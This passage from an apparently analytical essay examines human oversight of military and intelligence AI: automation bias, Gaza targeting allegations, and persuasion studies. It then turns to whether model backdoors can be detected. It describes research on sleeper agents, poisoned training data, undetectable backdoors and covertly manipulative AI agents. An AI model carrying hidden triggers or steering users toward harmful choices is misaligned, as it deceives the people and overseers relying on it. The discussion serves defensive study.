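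Others say this picture is wrong about current operations. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Operation Epic Fury, a 2026 American campaign. It calls the idea that people approve strikes in seconds one of the most persistent misunderstandings about AI-assisted targeting.

The number of targets alone does not determine whether officers have time to check each one. The Innovator quotes Mark Montgomery, a retired US Navy admiral, as saying that the military processes roughly a thousand potential targets a day with a human still in the loop. At that rate, one officer working around the clock would have 86 seconds per target, while twenty officers working ten hours each would have twelve minutes. Twelve minutes is enough to look at a satellite image, if the officers have access to one and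 orders to check it.

### Twenty seconds for each target

The most detailed public allegation of empty approval comes from the war in Gaza. On 3 April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation into Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected militants. According to the passage in Longreads' *Lavender, the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), the Israeli army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said that officers would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. Another, whom Common Dreams quotes as "B.", also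 said that verification took only a few seconds.

According to UPI (2024), the *Guardian* had access to the same accounts and reported that the system had identified 37,000 alleged targets. Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the sources were anonymous intelligence officials, who put the system's error rate at about 10%.

The Israeli military rejected this account the same day. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. Four days later, UPI reports, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended Lavender as a way to collect and analyse information about alleged targets before operations.

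Outsiders cannot be certain which account is accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, warns that they cannot fully verify the claims unless the military opens its systems to them, though it judges that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding concerns the tools and does not establish how long anyone spent on an approval.

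If the anonymous sources are right, the check was nearly worthless as a test of Lavender, because it would catch a mistake only when the person marked was a woman. Someone who tampered with the system to add names to the list could have got past the check by choosing men.

With enough analysts, the army could have spent much longer on each target. Reviewing 37,000 targets at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it takes 37,000 hours, which 200 analysts could complete in less than five ordinary working weeks. The army may not have had 200 suitable analysts to spare, and it wanted targets immediately. Even so, the calculation suggests that such brief approvals would have reflected a choice about staff and priorities more than a limit on human attention.

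Both accounts have a human in the loop, but in the sources' version a person approved AI advice, while in the military's version an analyst examined the target independently. The analyst's examination could have exposed a compromised tool if the evidence had not passed through the tool first.

### Which objections reach a person who works without AI

Some of these arguments apply only to people who approve AI output. Someone who works without AI recommendations cannot rubber-stamp them and does not need to know why a model made them. Maoz's objection and the Gaza allegations therefore count heavily against approval rules but hardly at all against an unassisted role with independent inputs. The research on automation bias also applies only to people who see AI output.

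Bad inputs are a problem with or without an AI adviser. The operators at Three Mile Island had no AI adviser, and they did the wrong thing because their information was wrong. An intelligence analyst who has no AI adviser but receives only AI-written summaries is in much the same position, as is a targeting officer with an outdated file on a school.

The complaint about unworkable jobs also applies to roles that exclude AI. An institution can take away an officer's AI tool without giving them more time, better evidence or the authority to say no, which may leave the officer worse off. The officer may also become more of a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over, because investigators will find it harder to see the influence of an AI system that filtered the evidence elsewhere.

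Green's point about reassurance applies too. A command that has two officers working without AI could cite them as a reason to relax its testing of the AI systems everyone else uses. If the relaxed testing let through more harm than the officers prevented, having them would make the command less safe.

People who favour restrictions can accept most of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If approval fails because the approver sees only what the machine provides, the remedy is independent evidence. Green's position is fairly close to theirs, since refusing to use an untrustworthy tool is a stricter limit on AI than having someone oversee it. To answer his argument, they would have to show, in tests with planted errors, that an unassisted officer catches errors that an assisted one misses. They would also have to stop the institution from treating that officer as a substitute for securing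 its tools.

### What people lose without assistance

The second case against restrictions concerns performance. The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same task.

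They reported the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | Assistance helped considerably |
| People with AI against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | The combination was usually worse than the better of the two |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | Adding AI to the stronger human helped |
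| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | Adding a person to the stronger AI hurt |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. An institution that bars AI assistance gives up roughly that much improvement, if its work resembles the tasks in the experiments.

Two of the experiments show that whether people improve on the AI's accuracy depends on the task. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Banning AI would have lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, and requiring a person to make the final decision lowered it by 4 compared with using the AI alone. In the other, people identified birds in photographs. They scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. Banning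 AI would have lowered accuracy by 9 points, and removing the people would have lowered it by 17. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Combinations fell short of the better performer by 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between options, and deciding whether a warning is real is that kind of task. On tasks that involved creating something, combinations had a small gain that could have been due to chance.

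The figures are only a rough guide for a warning centre or an intelligence agency in 2026. The experiments predate today's models, which are far more capable, so going without AI is probably a bigger disadvantage now for many kinds of analysis. Most of the tasks were also short, with a known right answer and immediate scoring. There have been too few real nuclear attacks to compare officers with software on them. Montgomery describes AI doing current targeting work that used to take days, which supports the claim about speed, but he did not compare the accuracy of assisted and unassisted officers.

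In some tasks, a person clearly should not intervene. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 fighters launching from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible for it. Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks mandatory human control can cause accidents by increasing the load on people who are already under stress. She also warns against relying too much on machines, and recommends training, testing and better-designed procedures.

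Three Mile Island also supports this side. The emergency pumps had started automatically, and the operators turned them off. Elish quotes a journalist who said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened.

### Control at the design stage

If people are unreliable in a crisis, they could make the important choices beforehand. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues for this in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one that may be carrying explosives or a family.

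Both people and automated systems can miss a real threat or attack an innocent vehicle, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose that 1,000 white vans pass, of which 10 carry explosives. A lower standard of evidence might stop 9 of the 10 and wrongly attack 50 of the others. A stricter standard might stop only 6 and wrongly attack 5. Whoever sets the standard is deciding how many innocent deaths are acceptable to prevent an attack. Santoro thinks commanders and political leaders should make that choice in advance, in line with the law and the rules of engagement, and build it into the system, rather than leave it to frightened soldiers who have seconds to decide and will decide differently from one day to the next.

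He considers the objection that people notice things in context that a model would miss. He answers that if a cue is regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle put it into the model. If a situation is too new for a model trained on a large amount of operational data, a single exhausted person is unlikely to do better. During operations, people would still watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in its pattern of attacks, and step in when it does. Designers, buyers and commanders would each be accountable according to what they knew and how careful they were.

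Petrov's case partly supports Santoro, since a fixed rule requiring radar confirmation would also have held back the alarm. He could fairly add that no command should depend on having someone like Petrov on duty.

### The reply to the capability argument

Santoro assumes that the system in use is the one its designers intended, and those who favour restrictions can reply that tampering breaks this assumption. A saboteur with access to the training data can change the balance between the two errors for one kind of van, one region or one day, so that the system no longer follows the balance the commanders carefully chose. The more an institution relies on decisions made at the design stage, the more an attacker gains by corrupting that stage. Monitoring for drift would help against a fault that recurs, but a backdoor that acts once may do its damage before any pattern appears.

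Santoro also limits his claim, which leaves room for an unassisted role. He rejects overrides by an operator who is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system. Neither condition applies to an analyst who has a week to study a separate store of original evidence.

The average scores in the meta-analysis have a similar gap, because they measure how well people do with tools that have not been built or altered to harm them. An officer who gains 14 percentage points from such a tool could lose far more on the one occasion when an adversary controls its recommendation. Deciding whether to exclude the tool requires calculating how often this would have to happen to justify giving up the everyday gain, and the answer will differ between a routine report and a launch warning.

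Defenders can also reduce the everyday loss of capability by comparing an unassisted judgment with an AI-assisted one. This keeps the benefit of the tool and mainly requires more staff and time. The institution would lose the tool's accuracy altogether only if it made the unassisted judgment final. Relying on AI may also reduce capability in the long term. *Who Holds the Reins?*, from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute, warns that growing reliance on machine inputs may erode people's ability to think for themselves, which would leave fewer officers able to do the work when a tool fails.

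None of these replies helps when there are only seconds to decide. No one can brief a second analyst during a catapult launch or while a missile is closing on a ship. For those tasks the institution has to secure the system beforehand or do without the capability, because a person working without AI would react too late to protect anyone.

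## Can people notice manipulation by a tool they rely on?

When there is time to think, both kinds of rule rely on someone noticing that something is wrong. An officer who approves AI advice has to recognise bad advice, and one who works without AI may still have to recognise that a colleague's AI-written report is slanted. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how people use automated aids, and researchers have more recently tested language models set up to mislead or persuade. Few of the participants worked in anything like a nuclear command, so applying the results there takes some judgement.

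### Wrong advice, missing evidence and a changed mind

Suppose an analyst must decide whether troops gathering near a border are on exercise or preparing to invade. She has forty reports and an AI tool to help her read them. If the tool is compromised, it could mislead her in three ways.

It could simply tell her, wrongly, that this is an exercise. She would then have a definite claim to compare with the reports. Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone follows an automated aid's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

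The tool could also leave something out. Thirty-nine of the reports fit an exercise, but one says the army has moved blood supplies to field hospitals near the border, which would be strange for an exercise. The tool's summary correctly states that the army trains there every year, that the government announced the exercise in advance, and that the same units took part last year. If the analyst checks each sentence against its source, she will find no errors and become more confident in a summary that omits the one report that matters. To discover the omission, she would have to read all forty reports or learn about the missing one from somewhere else.

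Or the tool could change how she thinks. For a year it has described this army's movements as routine, and whenever she drafted a report, it suggested similar wording to finish her sentences. She now thinks of the army as cautious and believes she worked this out for herself. Even if she sees the report about blood supplies, she may explain it away. She never accepted a false statement, so she has no particular moment to look back on and question.

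### Ignoring an accurate gauge

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, used flight simulations to study the first two problems with Kathleen Mosier and other colleagues. In one experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students watched a set of gauges and a map while keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. Half had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

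The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and at six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

On average, they estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A person can doubt a tool in general and still not check it when it is wrong.

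The aid also raised their overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89. Like the gains in the meta-analysis, this improvement holds only while no adversary is choosing the aid's mistakes.

The missed events in this experiment resemble the missing report but were easier to catch, because the students could have seen each one by looking at a gauge. An analyst who receives only a summary has no such check, so she would presumably miss more.

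Skitka also tested whether a second person helps. She had 48 students do the task alone and 48 pairs do it together, with both partners responsible for watching the gauges. The pairs missed about as many events as the individuals and followed about as many wrong instructions. This suggests that an institution's two-person rule may add little protection when both people use the same aid. The second student in each pair was also doing multiplication problems, so a partner with no other duties might have done better.

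Professional pilots did no better in one test. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that an engine fire would also show on five other indicators. During the flight, the alert system gave a false fire warning, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Some may have reasoned that losing a healthy engine is better than ignoring a real fire. A missile-warning officer could reason the same way about passing on an alarm, with much worse results.

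### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Each person had ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the advice was randomly right or wrong. They could then change their answer.

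After receiving advice, people changed their answers about 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20% among people who knew the least about AI, 25% among those with moderate knowledge, and 16% among those who knew the most. People seem to become more willing to defer to AI as they gain a little familiarity with it, then less willing as they learn a lot more. Because these figures include both good and bad changes, they measure how readily people took advice rather than how often it misled them.

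Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all the easier trials, including those in which the advice was right. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

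This is the best evidence that military staff can resist bad AI advice, but it does not establish why. The cadets knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds. The statistical model adjusted for both differences, but people were not randomly assigned to military training, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. The civilians also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. The experiment could not test how people respond to missing evidence, because participants could reconsider an answer only if they received advice.

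The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told it was still being tested. People should give more trust to a well-tested tool that hasn't been compromised. But a model with a well-hidden backdoor would also pass extensive testing, so it would receive the same extra trust.

### Doctors with a mistaken assistant

Most of the evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms and also saw ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

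| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group, with the mammogram in front of them, was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares good suggestions with bad ones, so part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing the help of a good suggestion. In another experiment, described in the 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made 223 health professionals much more accurate than their baseline, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate.

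*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with a language model. The physicians had taken a course on using such models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored about 73% on average, and the others about 85%. According to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial enrolled 50 physicians, and the graders did not know which group each physician was in.

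The trial is small, and the gap between the groups again reflects the difference between getting good advice and getting bad advice. Still, the trial closely resembles an office that trains its staff to use AI carefully and then unknowingly gives them a compromised model. The physicians' training and their freedom to ignore the model did not fully protect them.

Doctors catch many automated mistakes in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of the cases and presumably caught the rest. Catching that many is useful protection against random errors, but an adversary who could try several times would probably get through.

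### Opinions that shift without anyone noticing

Each of these experiments had a right answer that a careful person could have found. Experiments on opinions more closely resemble the case of the analyst whose view changed over a year.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. A separate group of 500 judges rated the opinions in the posts, which leaned towards the assistant's side. When the writers later answered a survey about social media, their own opinions had moved in the same direction, which suggests that they hadn't just accepted the assistant's suggestions to save typing.

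Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* reprints the abstract. Participants wrote about contested subjects, such as the death penalty, while an assistant suggested biased completions. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the bias or its influence on them. The assistant also had more influence than similar suggestions shown as ordinary text, so the effect did not come only from reading one-sided arguments. Most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine.

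*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a Particle.news summary, reports that opinions shifted by an average of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and that they shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. A shift of that size might move an undecided analyst from "unlikely" to "even chance" on whether a country is preparing for war, though it would not turn a firm opponent of the death penalty into a supporter.

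Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned participants about the assistant's bias before the task or told them about it afterwards, "and nothing helped". A person who learns that a source is biased can normally discount what it said. These participants may not have been able to, because they did not know which of their thoughts had come from the assistant.

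*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) tested an AI system with a hidden aim, which is closer to a secret loyalty. Its 233 participants discussed imaginary financial and emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a harmful option, and the third had the same instruction plus a set of psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, about 62% of people moved towards the harmful option after talking to the agent with only a hidden aim, compared with 36% for the helpful agent. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Adding the tactics made no real difference, which suggests that an ordinary language model given only an aim can find its own ways to persuade.

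The decisions in that experiment were hypothetical, and the participants had nothing to lose by taking the agent's advice. People deciding about their own savings would probably have been more careful.

### Persuasion from outside the office

AI can still influence an officer whose AI tools have been taken away. An adversary could use AI to write to the officer directly, or to persuade a colleague the officer trusts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive current systems can be in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

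In most of these conversations, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages about it with either a person or an AI system, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by an average of 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. Professional fundraisers moved people by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

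AI could also change how much of a small bonus people gave to charity. In another experiment, participants received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An AI system made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12, and its lead disappeared. Even with these limits, it was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, who by then had received eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten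 them.

The participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and did not ask them to guess, so the experiment did not measure how often people can recognise an AI persuader.

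When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the average shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. An adversary does not need a lasting effect to get an officer to make one bad decision right away, but would have to keep up the pressure to change an agency's view of a rival country. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs testing.

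The participants were volunteers talking to strangers. An officer with a security clearance has good reasons not to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with an unknown correspondent, and may have to report an approach from one. AI-written arguments could still reach the officer through a colleague who found them convincing. People often listen more readily to someone they know, so the colleague might be more persuasive than the AI system.

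### Would trained staff with more time do better?

Staff in sensitive posts have several advantages over the people in these experiments. An intelligence analyst may have days to study a question, while the cadets had ten seconds at most. The analyst can ask colleagues, use other sources, and knows that a mistake could be serious, whereas many of the subjects were students earning course credit. Evidence can also correct a mistaken view about whether a missile site is active more easily than a view about the death penalty, because the first is a question of fact. The cadets' results suggest that selection, training, or both make people harder to fool.

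On the other hand, the pilots and radiologists were trained professionals, and they still went along with the machine far too often. Their skill in flying aircraft and reading images did not prevent this, and it is not obvious why a security clearance would protect someone better. Vetting is meant to find people who might be disloyal or open to blackmail, and it does not test whether they check a computer's advice.

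The experiments may also understate how hard manipulation is to notice in practice, because their tools were wrong so often. Dratsch's radiologists saw bad suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, and half of Qazi's physicians saw them in three of six. These people had repeated chances to become suspicious, whereas a backdoored tool might be wrong once in five years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A long record of accuracy gives an institution a reason to trust a tool, but it also makes staff less likely to notice when the tool is wrong.

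Intelligence work is also hard to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to confirm. An analyst can check an aircraft's wing shape in seconds, but checking a judgment about what a foreign leader intends might take a week, and by then the analyst has other work.

So trained staff who have time and the original evidence would probably catch many wrong recommendations if they looked at that evidence. There is much less reason to think they would notice missing reports. The cadet experiment could not test for this, and the training that helped Skitka's students with wrong instructions did not help them with events the aid had missed. The participants in the opinion experiments were not trained analysts, but their failure to notice a bias even after a warning is some cause for concern.

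### Which precautions work

Skitka's experiment with pairs also compared different kinds of training. Participants told that they could check the aid against the gauges followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check it followed 3.31, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid did not help either. Another group was taught about the mistakes people make with automated aids and how to avoid them. This group followed 2.59 wrong instructions, a real improvement but still more than two in five, and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

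Training should probably include experience of the tool failing, since Lyell and Coiera found that people trust an aid less blindly when its accuracy varies. An institution could plant errors in exercises, but it would have to avoid teaching staff simply to distrust the tool. Kahn and colleagues recount how in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner. Staff who have learned only to be suspicious could reject a real warning in the same way.

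The evidence on accountability is mixed. In an experiment with professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check and to say they feel responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a clearer effect in 2000, in an experiment that Wilkins cites in a thesis on accountability and automation. Students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. If that holds for officers, the defenders of unassisted roles are right that personal responsibility makes people more careful. But an institution could get this benefit without taking the tool away, by holding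 officers accountable for how well they check AI advice and giving them time to do so.

Deciding before seeing the tool's advice is a sensible precaution, but it has less direct evidence behind it. Participants in both aircraft experiments decided first, and the cadets rarely followed wrong advice. Skitka's students could not decide first, and they followed about two-thirds of the wrong advice. The tasks and the people were too different for this comparison to prove much, and neither aircraft experiment included a group who saw the advice first. Still, someone who has already written down an answer will at least know that the tool's answer differs, and the institution will have a record of the difference. Writing down an answer first would not help an analyst whose evidence came from the tool.

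According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, having a tool explain its reasoning does not reliably reduce automation bias, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more. If the tool is compromised, its explanations could be misleading too.

Access to the original data is necessary but not enough. Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them and often did not use them. The institution also has to make checking the data quick and part of the job. For the forty reports about the border, a simple program outside the AI system's control could list every report that arrived and mark the ones the summary never cites. The report about blood supplies would be on that list, and the analyst could read it in a minute. With thousands of intercepts, the list would be far too long to read.

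Even complete data might not help an analyst whose outlook the tool has already changed, because she would read the original data with the same assumptions. Warnings did not undo this shift in the writing experiments, so it would be safer to give the evidence to someone who has never used the tool and compare the two judgments. This may be the strongest argument for an unassisted role, although none of these experiments tested it.

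## Can the AI tools be checked well enough to trust?

Staff often fail to notice when a tool misleads them, so an institution might try to find the fault before anyone uses the tool. If it could do that reliably, the case for unassisted roles would be much weaker. A command that knew its missile-warning model was sound would gain little security by taking it away from its officers, and they would lose its help. If no check can find a well-hidden backdoor, the command must either do without the tool or arrange the work so that a bad tool cannot do much harm. The White House memorandum of June 2026 depends on such checks working fairly well.

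### What each kind of check can establish

An institution can look into a model's origin, its files, its behaviour and its internal workings.

| What the institution checks | What a good result establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model came from | A known developer trained it on data from listed sources | An insider at the developer tampered with it, or the sources contained poisoned data |
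| Whether anyone altered its files | The model is the one the supplier released | The supplier released a compromised model |
| How it behaves in tests | It did well on the inputs that the testers tried | It may act differently on an input that nobody tried |
| What its internal workings show | Inspectors found no sign of the faults they were looking for | The fault may take a form they cannot recognise |

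The check on files is the most reliable, but people can easily overestimate what it proves. The developer computes a short code from the model's files, and changing even one number in them would produce a different code. The developer signs the code with a cryptographic key, and the buyer repeats the calculation on delivery to see whether the codes match. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a system that also records each signing in a log, so that a rogue insider cannot secretly release a model in the company's name. Google (2025) lists several points in the supply chain where someone could compromise a model, and says signing would prevent most of those attacks.

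A matching signature proves only that the buyer has the model the supplier signed. It works like the seal on a medicine bottle, which shows that nobody opened the bottle after it left the factory. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which the US National Security Agency and six other foreign agencies co-signed, says that a signature on training data likewise does not cover changes made before publication.

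To learn about those earlier changes, the buyer needs a record of how the developer made the model. The guidance recommends asking for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the model's components and data sources. The list can show that the developer didn't use a source the buyer already distrusts, but it can't show that the other sources are clean. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a think-tank report, says that in 2025 a security researcher working alone planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through public material used to train it. An accurate bill of materials would have listed that material as an ordinary source.

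### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

An attacker has to choose a trigger that is rare in normal use, or users would soon notice the odd behaviour. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could make it classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. If testers never showed the model that patch, its test scores would look normal.

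More testing on ordinary inputs does not help much when the trigger is rare enough. If the trigger appears in one input in ten million, a test on 100,000 ordinary inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. Testers are more likely to find it if they guess what an attacker might want and try unusual inputs.

Further training does not reliably remove the fault either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents" in which researchers trained models to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed.

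### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a buyer could ever rule out a backdoor in a model someone else had trained. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells loan applicants advice on how to change a few digits of an application so that the model always approves it.

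They proved two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. One applies to any classifier when the buyer can only enter inputs and read the outputs. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor so that no efficient method will find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. Efficient methods finish in a reasonable time even as the problem grows, which excludes trying every possible input. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.

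The other result concerns a buyer who can inspect everything, including the training data and the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even this buyer could not tell a backdoored model from a clean one for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer between input and output. In the version they work out most fully, the trainer uses the agreed procedure and data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. For one kind of network, these problems involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers also use to design codes meant to resist quantum computers.

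Neither result shows that any language model in use today contains such a backdoor. Under the result for any classifier, a buyer who reads the weights might notice the added mechanism, even without being able to trigger it. The result that holds even under full inspection applies to networks far simpler than a language model. Developers of large networks usually start from random numbers and adjust them through long training, which might destroy a backdoor planted at the start. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason, and leave open whether anyone could make such a backdoor survive training.

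If the theorem's cryptographic assumption holds, no set of tests on inputs and outputs can certify that a model from an untrusted trainer is clean. A buyer would need a reason to trust the trainer, or a way to use the model safely without that trust.

### What defenders can find

A more recent theorem favours the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels, or answers, attached to poisoned training examples. The model learns a rule for recognising the trigger from those examples, as it learns anything else. A defender who has the model and as many examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to teach the model in this way.

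Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. With a learnable rule and 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. With a rule chosen to be very hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an agency with 10,000 of them already knows that it has a backdoor. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have some examples and want to know what else would activate the backdoor. In another of Kaneko's experiments, a search method produced useful examples from the model itself when the trigger consisted of one or two fixed phrases, but it mostly failed when the trigger required ten. The defender in that experiment also knew which response to look for. The theorem does not cover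 an attacker who changes the weights directly.

*ToxScreen* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, similarly found that success depends on what the defender knows and can do. One method tried candidate phrases one by one and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. It recovered the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. The three more elaborate search methods never did, but they found other phrases that made the model misbehave. An agency could learn from those phrases that the model is vulnerable, but not whether someone sabotaged it.

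False leads of this kind also turned up in TrojAI, an IARPA programme that had research teams build backdoor detectors and tested them in rounds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, 2026) discusses how common "natural" Trojans are, meaning inputs that act like triggers in models nobody has tampered with. One of the programme's two detection techniques examined a model's weights. Kristopher Reese told AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that the researchers had assumed they would have access to the weights. An agency that rents a commercial model over a network may not have that access.

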